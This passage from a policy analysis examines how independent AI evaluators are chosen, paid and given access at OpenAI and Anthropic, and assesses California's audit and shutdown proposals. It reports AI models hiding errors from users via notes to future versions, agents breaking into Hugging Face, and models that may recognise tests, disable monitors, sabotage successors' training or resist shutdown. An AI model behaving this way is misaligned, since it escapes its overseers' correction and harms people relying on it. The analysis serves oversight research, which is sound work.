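| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | State law, but developer sets its own risk limits | Developer, if it wants an audit | Usually developer | Developer | Developer |
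| Illinois (SB 315, from 2028) | State defines the harms, developer sets the limits | Developer | Developer | Developer, then the state and public with redactions | Developer, though the state can seek fines |
| EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | EU sets the duties, developer sets its criteria for acceptable risk | Developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Developer and the AI Office | Developer, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
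| White House Accord | Developer, with joint industry standards to follow | Developer | Not specified, presumably developer | Committee of the developer's board | Developer |

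## What outside evaluators could see and publish in 2026

Under most of these arrangements, the developer decides what an outside evaluator may see. Evaluators used to test whatever finished model the company gave them. In 2026 several asked to work inside the companies as embedded evaluators while models were still in training. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September to allow this. By December the two companies had chosen at least five organisations between them, and one was publicly complaining about its access to OpenAI.

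### What a test of the finished model misses

A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training. Outside evaluators usually got the last checkpoint, shortly before the public did. Their time with a model before its release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. With less than a week, an evaluator can do little more than run tests it has already written.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing at the last checkpoint isn't enough. Companies use new models for their own work long before they sell them, so a model could do serious harm, such as tampering with the training of its successor, before any outsider has tested it. Much of the risk also lies in the company's procedures. Testing a model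 won't reveal that the monitoring software covers only some of the copies in use, or that nobody reads its warnings at weekends.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model that can do this could seem harmless to evaluators and then act differently once deployed. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would pass those too.

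Rare behaviour is hard to catch even if the model cannot recognise a test. Suppose a model switches off a safety check in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who gives it 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of seeing this even once. If the developer's staff have given the model 200,000 tasks, their records should contain about 20 cases.

Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments" routinely. The assessor would study earlier checkpoints, the model's attempts at its training tasks, the rewards it received for them, and how the developer responded to warning signs. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group. A model may do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, but an outsider needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained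 it to pass.

OpenAI has published its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research also tested this model for deception and sabotage in July 2026 and, according to its *Scheming research*, compared it with checkpoints from before the release. But an evaluator who can only give a model tasks is much less likely to find such instructions than one who can read the training records.

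These arguments seem right, although Apollo would get more work if developers accepted them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers think permanent outside observers could have prevented this. That stronger claim is less convincing. OpenAI's safety staff were already inside the company and did not prevent the break-in, so outside observers would have had to notice something the staff had missed or be more willing to object.

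Better access also doesn't improve the tests, and an embedded evaluator with complete access could still ask the wrong questions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it remains unclear what a good evaluation is.

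### The September promises

Anthropic was the first to pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that they might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

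The comparison with an employee sets a high standard. An engineer who wonders why a training run stopped can usually look at the code, search the company's chat from that day and ask whoever was on duty, without knowing in advance which document she needs. An outsider who must request each item can ask only about things they already suspect.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The access Anthropic describes is broader than anything OpenAI has since agreed to. Anthropic also concedes that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting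 or funding.

Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

The letter has a point, because the expected penalty for a false report has to exceed the value of keeping the client to deter one. Suppose the evaluation is worth $10 million in profit to Accenture, the joint business is worth another $90 million, and a false report has a 10% chance of coming to light. If only the evaluation were at stake, a penalty of just over $100 million would be enough. With the joint business also at stake, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion.

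Accenture has an incentive to report accurately because its many other clients would not like to learn that it had signed a false report. But the partnership probably matters more to the people who run it than to the firm as a whole. Anthropic could reduce the problem by having a second evaluator with no business ties repeat some of the work. Anthropic is already discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

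### The summer visits to OpenAI

Before it made its promise, OpenAI had let two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that they had to give most of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

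Six days is short for an investigation of this size, and more time would have let the researchers check more of the agents' conclusions by hand. But OpenAI had to arrange the visits quickly, and a quick, imperfect review was probably more useful than a thorough one a year later.

A separate pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, tested how embedded evaluation might work. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

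OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood had also given up the right to disclose those redactions, a right they had kept in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Suppose an evaluator makes ten findings and the developer removes the three worst for security reasons. Unless a note says that three are missing, readers won't know to be careful and will take the other seven for the full set, even though every sentence is true. Disclosing that redactions were made weakens the developer's security very little, so the right to do so is useful for evaluators to insist on. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

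### The Apollo agreement

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented them as the first phase of a longer programme and said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro quoted OpenAI as promising the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

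Apollo published the most detailed terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would look for subversion, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as a model trying to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. The team would test four claims:

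- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion while OpenAI was using it internally.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the training claim, Apollo might look for tasks where the model earned a higher reward by disabling a monitor than by doing the work. The claim about internal use is harder to establish because "never" covers every copy of the model and every day it ran. If Apollo saw complete records for 90% of that use, it could report that it had found no attempts there, but one attempt in the remaining 10% would make the claim false.

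OpenAI agreed to provide the relevant code, training data and results of training runs, including the rewards and any available records of the model's reasoning. Apollo can also query intermediate checkpoints. But UA.News reports that this access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically infeasible to provide, that poses a security risk or that it needs to protect as intellectual property, but it may not withhold material merely because it looks bad.

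That last promise is valuable but hard to enforce. A training record that embarrasses OpenAI will usually also contain trade secrets, so the company will often have a permitted reason for withholding it. If Apollo hasn't seen the record, it can't judge whether OpenAI withheld it to protect trade secrets or to avoid embarrassment.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This may well deter employees from raising concerns about their own teams.

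Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on the three remaining claims. Each will set out its methods, its limitations and the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Unlike METR and Redwood in the summer, Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

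### What an employee says in conversation

Apollo agreed that it may publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation of this rule.

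Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that the monitoring system was off for a weekend in October. If the researcher has access to the system's logs and finds a gap for those two days, she can publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation. Without access, she has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, she can report that it declined to attest to information bearing on the claim about internal use, but not what the engineer told her.

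The rule has a reasonable justification, because engineers can be mistaken or repeat rumours about another team, and a published report gives their remarks more authority than they deserve. But the rule gives OpenAI the most power over information that doesn't appear in any record, such as a manager's remark that a test should not delay a launch. An evaluator can usually confirm such a remark only by interviewing someone else who heard it, and that interview is another employee discussion covered by the rule.

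How much readers can learn from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose Apollo asks about 50 statements, of which 10 are damaging and 40 are harmless:

| OpenAI declines to attest to | Total refusals | Share of refusals that conceal something damaging |
|---|---|---|
| 8 damaging and 4 harmless statements | 12 | 67% |
| 8 damaging and 20 harmless statements | 28 | 29% |

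OpenAI conceals the same eight damaging statements in both cases. In the second, each refusal looks much less suspicious because OpenAI is cautious in general. Apollo could help readers by publishing the number of requests and refusals, along with the broad subject of each.

### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

Under its agreement, METR has a narrower scope than Apollo but more freedom within it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks. It can sample the relevant checkpoints and read records of the model's attempts and of what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Apollo has to assess four fixed claims, whereas METR can choose its own priorities and follow up whatever it finds, which suits a search for failures that nobody has predicted.

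METR's search covers only a single run, which is an obvious weakness. If the same training method caused a problem in a smaller run in the spring, METR would find it only if it happened again in this one. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted independent experimenters to have, ideally, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools.

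The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed to follow the summer assessment with a second one, of OpenAI's monitoring. This would let METR check whether the earlier fixes worked.

Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will look for gaps and possible improvements in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its later stages of training. Its review will assess OpenAI's testing more than the model itself. If OpenAI questions a model about deception only in English, for example, Transluce might recommend adding other languages. According to Mother Jones, Transluce will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. This restriction particularly hinders a search for gaps, because OpenAI is unlikely to approve a document whose importance it has overlooked.

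Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire describes its access as "deep" but says little about what that includes. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some as the work goes on.

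As Mowshowitz says, this looks a lot like contract work. A firm that helps repair a model has a stake in the repair, which is why California's AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a similar offer still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. These incentives make Goodfire a poor choice to tell the public whether OpenAI's models are safe, though they don't make its work less useful to OpenAI.

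### Is this the access of an employee?

Most of the critics think it plainly isn't. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of them can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, where employees discuss their work with one another. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to check its judgements but not to doubt the terms it quotes.)

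The interviews and the messages matter most when a company has made a mistake that it doesn't know about. Von Arx argues that interviewing employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. Internal messages have a further advantage, because employees wrote them before they knew that an evaluator would ask. If someone wrote in June that a monitor kept missing things and a colleague replied that the problem could wait until after the launch, an interview in December is unlikely to recover that exchange as accurately.

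OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list, and they can get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the access, saying it was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

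The industry has not agreed on a standard. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), acknowledges that evaluators' different positions and interests lead to different norms of disclosure. But OpenAI already had Apollo's principles, published in September, and METR's proposal, published in October, to draw on, and it chose to offer METR less than METR had proposed.

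The need for security is a better defence. CNA reports that AI companies worry an evaluator's staff could take valuable information to a rival. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat this as a real obstacle and point out that evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees an evaluator's private test questions, it can train the model to answer them, and the evaluator has to write new ones.

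Security justifies some of OpenAI's restrictions better than others. It is a good reason to keep laptops in the building and accompany visitors. It is also a good reason not to give outsiders all of Slack, which will contain trade secrets, customers' information and employees' private business. OpenAI could instead let evaluators choose search terms and have a lawyer remove private messages from the results. Security is a much weaker reason for the company to pick the interviewees, because an evaluator who may already read source code adds little risk by talking to an engineer OpenAI did not put forward.

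EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December, within three weeks of the announcement, that in Apollo's view OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that the company was treating the job as limited to a single part of the training of a single model. Researchers at Nightingale thought this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. Transluce also said its own pilot did not offer employee-like access.

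If Meinke is right, some of the four claims would be affected more than others. Apollo might still say something useful about whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but it could hardly say whether the model ever attempted subversion in internal use, one of the claims it had come to test. In November, Mowshowitz held both that people should be glad OpenAI had admitted credible evaluators when nobody forced it to, and that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's promise. Both views still seem right, though there is now more evidence for the second.

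### Paying in money and paying in access

Evaluators differ widely in what they earn from developers. METR has long had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Chen and colleagues report that testing a single AI agent on one cybersecurity benchmark can use up tens of thousands of dollars' worth of credits.

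Apollo has had a wider range of relationships. By its own account, in its early years it attacked an OpenAI product to find weaknesses before release, advised AI companies and developed tests under contract for the British government's AI safety institute. It now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If a developer became an important Watcher customer, Apollo would have the same kind of conflict of interest as Accenture. The conflict would be especially awkward when Apollo had to judge whether that developer's monitoring was good enough.

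Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in evaluating it. The rule keeps a researcher who owns shares in OpenAI out of evaluations of OpenAI, but it doesn't address Apollo's own interest in being invited back.

An evaluator that refuses all payment from developers has that interest too. Suppose a nonprofit raises $5 million a year, mostly from donors who support it because it can see inside AI companies. If one of the two largest companies withdraws access after an unwelcome report, some of those donors may go elsewhere. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. The small number of companies to evaluate probably explains much of it.

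Employees who help the evaluators are even more exposed. Before OpenAI announced the agreements, it fired three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they were worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

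The timing does not show that OpenAI fired them for supporting outside evaluation, and companies can have legitimate, undisclosed reasons for dismissing people. Former employees may also judge their old employer harshly. But if an engineer thinks there is even a 5% chance of losing a job she could not easily replace for being frank with a visitor from METR, she has a reason to give short answers. OpenAI could reduce this fear by promising in writing not to punish anyone for what they tell an assessor, and by allowing some interviews without a manager's knowledge.

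### The four tests applied

For the five embedded evaluators, the four tests of independence give roughly these answers:

| Evaluator | Who hires and pays | Where the findings go | What it can see | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic does both | Reporting standards not settled | Access like an employee's, as promised | The fee and the joint business |
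| Apollo, at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | OpenAI, then the public with redactions | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff | Future access |
| METR, at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it, and METR's policy is to take no payment | OpenAI, then the public with redactions | Records and checkpoints from one large training run | Future access |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | OpenAI, then the public with redactions | Approved models, documents and researchers | Future access |
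| Goodfire, at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published | Model internals during training | Future access and business for its software |

Every evaluator fails the test on hiring, because the company under assessment chose it. They differ on the other tests. Accenture has been promised the widest access but has the largest commercial tie, while METR probably has the weakest financial tie but may look at only one run. A developer that wanted a credible assessment could give METR the access that Anthropic has promised Accenture.

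OpenAI chose four groups instead of one, which offers some protection. If each had a 30% chance of noticing a serious problem and they worked independently on the same material, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would notice it. But OpenAI gave them different tasks, so a problem in a smaller training run might be visible to only one of them or to none. It would help to let the evaluators compare notes, at least about which parts of the company none of them has seen.

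Apollo's strongest term is the right to describe limits, and Apollo complained publicly before its final report. An evaluator too afraid of losing access would have kept quiet until the pilot was over. OpenAI's choice of assessors for its next phase will make it clearer whether Apollo is penalised for this.

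## Whether separation can be carried over to AI audits

The case for outside audits of AI developers rests largely on an analogy. Risk managers with nothing to gain from a loan reduced defaults at a bank, and auditors whom the polluters could not choose reported more honestly in Gujarat, so independent auditors should make AI releases safer too. The analogy works only if five things are true of AI:

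1. Someone other than the developer can measure the risk.
2. The assessor can get the access needed to measure it.
3. The assessor's income does not depend on the finding.
4. Someone other than the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.
5. The assessor's opinion changes the decision.

An audit stops a dangerous release only if all five premises hold in that case, so one weak premise can make the audit likely to fail even when the other four are strong. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and the premises hold independently of each other. If each has an 80% chance of holding, the audit stops the release about 33% of the time. If four have a 95% chance and the fifth has only a 20% chance, it stops the release about 16% of the time. Raising the four strong premises to 100% would increase that to only 20%, while raising the weak one to 60% would increase it to 49%.

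### Measuring a harm that has not happened

Banks and pollution inspectors measure the harm itself, or something close to it, such as whether a borrower has defaulted or whether a boiler's soot exceeds the legal limit. An AI evaluator measures a stand-in, such as how many of 20 simulated cyberattacks a model completes. Someone then has to judge what 12 out of 20 implies about attacks on real hospitals and banks, and experts have no agreed method for doing so.

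A saved model checkpoint is in one respect easier to check than factory emissions, because it doesn't change. Waste water has flowed away by the time anyone doubts a reading, but a second evaluator can test exactly the same model a year later. If the first evaluator reported 8 successes out of 20 and the second finds 17, the first would need to explain the difference.

Nobody can check the step from test scores to real harm in this way, because the worst harms are so rare. Suppose an auditor estimates that each new model brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, but the true chance is 1 in 100. The chance of getting through 50 releases without a catastrophe is then 61%, compared with 95% if the auditor had been right. Fifty releases without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show whether the auditor was accurate or had understated the risk tenfold.

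Some models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers had noticed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for an AI model is to search the records of what it did when people used it for real work. Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had done, so someone could in principle have asked them. But if a model picks up such behaviour in training, there may be nobody at the company who knows about it.

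Outsiders can measure what a model does in a test, but they can't precisely measure how likely it is to cause a disaster. The developer can't either, and an outsider with the same access could probably estimate it about as well, so this weakens the analogy with lending less than it may seem. The bigger difference is that a less precise estimate depends more on its assumptions, so the choice of assessment policy matters more for an AI model than for a mortgage.

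### Access to a moving target

Berg's risk managers worked from the applicants' documents, and an engineer in Gujarat could put a probe in the chimney. But nearly all the evidence about an AI model is on its developer's computers, and much of it is commercially valuable. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators show how much a developer can withhold when access is voluntary.

A law can change this more easily than it can create a reliable measure of catastrophic risk. Illinois will give auditors the materials they reasonably need. California's experts have proposed that auditors get sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under the proposal, a developer could still cut trade secrets from the public version but could no longer hide a bad finding from the state.

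The speed of AI releases is a harder problem. A textile factory may run the same boiler for ten years, so an audit from last spring is still of some use. Suppose an AI developer releases a new version every six weeks and a full audit takes ten weeks. If the auditor starts when a version is finished, the next one will be out before the auditor reports. Either the developer delays the release or the auditor reports on a model that customers have stopped using.

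The auditor can avoid this by starting during training and re-examining only what has changed between versions. That requires an almost permanent presence in the company. After two years there, the auditor will know where to look but will also have friends among the staff, and may find it awkward to accuse them of carelessness. Rotating the audit staff regularly would help, if there were enough qualified replacements.

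### Five developers and four auditors

Independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, has pointed out (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so the pressure he described must come at least partly from the need for access, not just from fees.

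Frontier AI has far fewer clients and auditors than Gujarat had. Suppose five developers each need one $10 million audit a year, and four qualified firms do only these audits.

If the developers choose their own auditors and each firm gets some work, three firms have one client each and the fourth has two. Suppose an honest but harsh report is certain to lose the client. Even if a firm caught filing a false report loses its licence, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of being caught exceeds the client's share of the firm's profits. For the three firms with one client, that share is 100%, so no amount of checking can make honesty more profitable. If a harsh report loses the client only one time in four, the chance of being caught still has to be above 25% for these firms.

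Now suppose the state assigns the auditors by lot each year and ensures that all four firms get work. Three of them still receive their whole year's income from one developer, but the developer can't take that income away, because the lottery decides who audits it next year. If the developers also pool their fees, they pay $50 million into a fund that pays each firm $12.5 million, so no developer can negotiate the fee of the firm auditing it.

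| Arrangement | Largest client's share of each firm's income | Can the client send the work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose and pay | 100%, 100%, 100% and 50% | Yes |
| State assigns by lot, developers pay | The same in any one year, but about 20% over many years | No |
| State assigns by lot, pool pays | 20% for every firm | No |

Ties between auditors and developers make the lottery less random. Suppose the founders of one firm own shares in a developer, and another firm's only cyber expert ran that developer's cyber tests until last spring. AB 1405 would probably rule out the first firm, and the second could not use its expert for the job. That leaves the developer with two possible auditors. If a state rotation rule also bars a firm from auditing the same developer two years running, the two firms will alternate, and both they and the developer will know that each firm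 returns after two years.

If ties exclude the same two firms from auditing any of the five developers, the remaining two firms share five clients. Even when developers choose their auditors, the largest client then provides 33% of one firm's income and 50% of the other's, so both depend less on a single client than most of the four firms did before. However, if each firm can do only two proper audits a year, either one developer goes unaudited or every audit becomes less thorough.

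The state also loses its main threat, because it can hardly revoke one firm's licence when the other could not take over all the work, and both firms will know this. Suppose the worst penalty the state would really impose is a $5 million fine. Ignoring its costs, a firm would then profit from protecting a $10 million client even if it were certain to be caught. Rules against conflicts of interest are therefore much more useful when there are enough auditors to replace the ones they exclude. For AI, it may be worth training more auditors before making the rules much stricter.

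### Limits and consequences

The law sets pollution limits for factories, whereas AI developers mostly set their own risk limits. No technical obstacle prevents a legislature from setting them, but it could not simply copy pollution law. A limit of "no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe" would be unenforceable, because nobody can measure the chance that accurately. The state would instead have to limit stand-ins such as test scores, or require particular safeguards. These rules go out of date quickly, and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer.

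Even a sound finding, measured against a fixed limit, has no effect if the developer may ignore it. The risk managers Berg studied could stop a loan, and Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. AI auditors have no veto, and no regulator regularly acts on their reports.

Giving auditors' opinions more force would also put auditors under more pressure, because delays are expensive. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $100 million a week, and the auditor wants four more weeks to work on its safeguards. The delay would cost the developer $400 million, or 40 times the auditor's fee. The public should accept the delay if it reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. The threshold is actually lower, since many customers would lose little by using a rival's model. But the developer would bear the full cost of the delay and perhaps very little of the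 cost of a disaster.

### What California's experts recommended

In November 2026 California published recommendations that are relevant to all five premises. The Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who developed the idea of licensed private regulators for AI. Governor Newsom presented the 85-page plan in Washington on 18 November and called it "a template" for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

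The most important change is that the state would set the limits. Under the plan, it would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests.

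This leaves IVOs to set much of the assessment policy. Suppose the state decides that a model must not give meaningful help with making a chemical weapon. One IVO might ask the model 50 textbook questions, while another might have a chemist work with it for a month. If developers can choose their IVO, they have an obvious reason to prefer the one that asks 50 questions. The state could prevent this by specifying a minimum test, but it would then need technical staff, and its lack of such staff is a large part of the argument for using IVOs.

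The proposals under consideration in Newsom's September order, which commissioned the recommendations, also included a requirement that independent third parties write the safety plans for frontier AI companies (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). This would stop developers from writing their own limits, but an outside organisation that wrote a company's plan and then audited the company against it would be reviewing its own work.

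CalMatters reports that the experts want the state to license IVOs and revoke the licences of any that lack independence or technical skill. They also want it to consider having officials assign auditors, instead of letting companies hire them. In the example of the five developers, assignment improved honesty far more than the threat of revocation did, so it is a pity that the experts only asked the state to consider it.

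The experts also recommend a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud that would give researchers and others access to computing power. Unlike pooled funding, the surcharge would not make auditors more independent of their clients. It might make audits worse, because a company that can negotiate an audit's scope could respond to the higher price by buying a smaller audit. A 10% surcharge on five $10 million audits a year would raise $5 million, which the state could spend on re-checks instead of CalCompute.

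Two of the experts' other recommendations could raise the chance that someone catches a false report. One would extend California's protection of AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, who are often the most willing to talk. The other would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. An auditor who had recently called a company's controls excellent would then have to explain an incident while people still remembered the audit.

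### The power to switch a model off

California's experts would also let officials order a developer to shut down a model. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order once the danger passed, and investigate what went wrong.

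Khaberni's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a news account in Arabic, says the Californian report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable. Developers would have to prepare for a shutdown with their cloud providers, and independent technical bodies would periodically test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Those tests have a big advantage over most AI evaluations because the auditor can directly observe whether every copy stops running.

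The shutdown power gives an assessor's warning consequences in an emergency, but most audit findings are less urgent. An IVO might report, for example, that a developer's filters stop 80% of dangerous requests when the state's standard is 95%. This would not be an imminent catastrophe, so the shutdown power would not apply. A suspensive opinion would work better, since the developer could not release the model until it had improved the filters and the IVO had retested them.

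### Objections to the plan

The most serious objection on grounds of separation is that the plan could give the state too many roles. The state would set the standards, license the auditors, perhaps assign them, receive their findings and decide on a shutdown. The developer would no longer control the assessors, but the policy-setter might. Some of the largest AI companies are in California and pay taxes there, so a governor who feared they might leave could assign them lenient auditors. A governor who wanted to look tough could assign strict ones. In either case the political choice would look like a technical finding, as it did when the minister skewed the estimate for the battery factory.

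The state could reduce this danger by assigning auditors by lot, through a body whose members serve fixed terms, because an assigned auditor is only as independent as the official who assigns them. It would also have to publish its standards before the auditors start work.

Developers might also object that the state is their opponent in court. The week Newsom released the plan, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. If an auditor has to hand unredacted findings to the state, engineers may worry that their candid remarks will end up in a lawsuit. This is a fair concern, but California could address it with a rule like the federal one that keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports out of damages suits. Prosecutors would still be free to collect their own evidence.

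Anthropic has been polite about the plan so far, but has not committed to any particular rule. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report move the conversation forward on independent evaluation. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), several of the largest developers fiercely opposed SB 1047, California's last attempt to require outside audits and a shutdown mechanism, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Developers may well oppose the new bills too once they contain specific duties and penalties.

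Other critics think the plan is too weak. The experts want the state to have the power to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, but *Newsom*, a page by the grassroots campaign AI Special Session, quotes them as saying "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want the cap now, because by the time the danger is clear it may be too late to act. Their point has some force, given how little anyone can measure in advance. But the disagreement is mainly about how much risk to accept under uncertainty. An auditor can't settle that, and elected legislators are the right people to do so.

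The plan has also drawn praise, much of it from people who work on auditing or AI safety. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), compiled from the governor's press releases, mentions AVERI, a nonprofit working on third-party audits of frontier AI. AVERI's field would grow under the plan, so its support is weaker evidence than support from an organisation with nothing to gain.

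### A plan without a law

None of these recommendations had become law by the start of December. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office.

The calendar made this unlikely. California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and all pending bills lapsed. The new Legislature planned to meet for about two hours on 7 December, then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli expected lawmakers to leave AI regulation until January.

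To save more time, Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an order the following week to let agencies prepare for AI laws that the Legislature had not yet passed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

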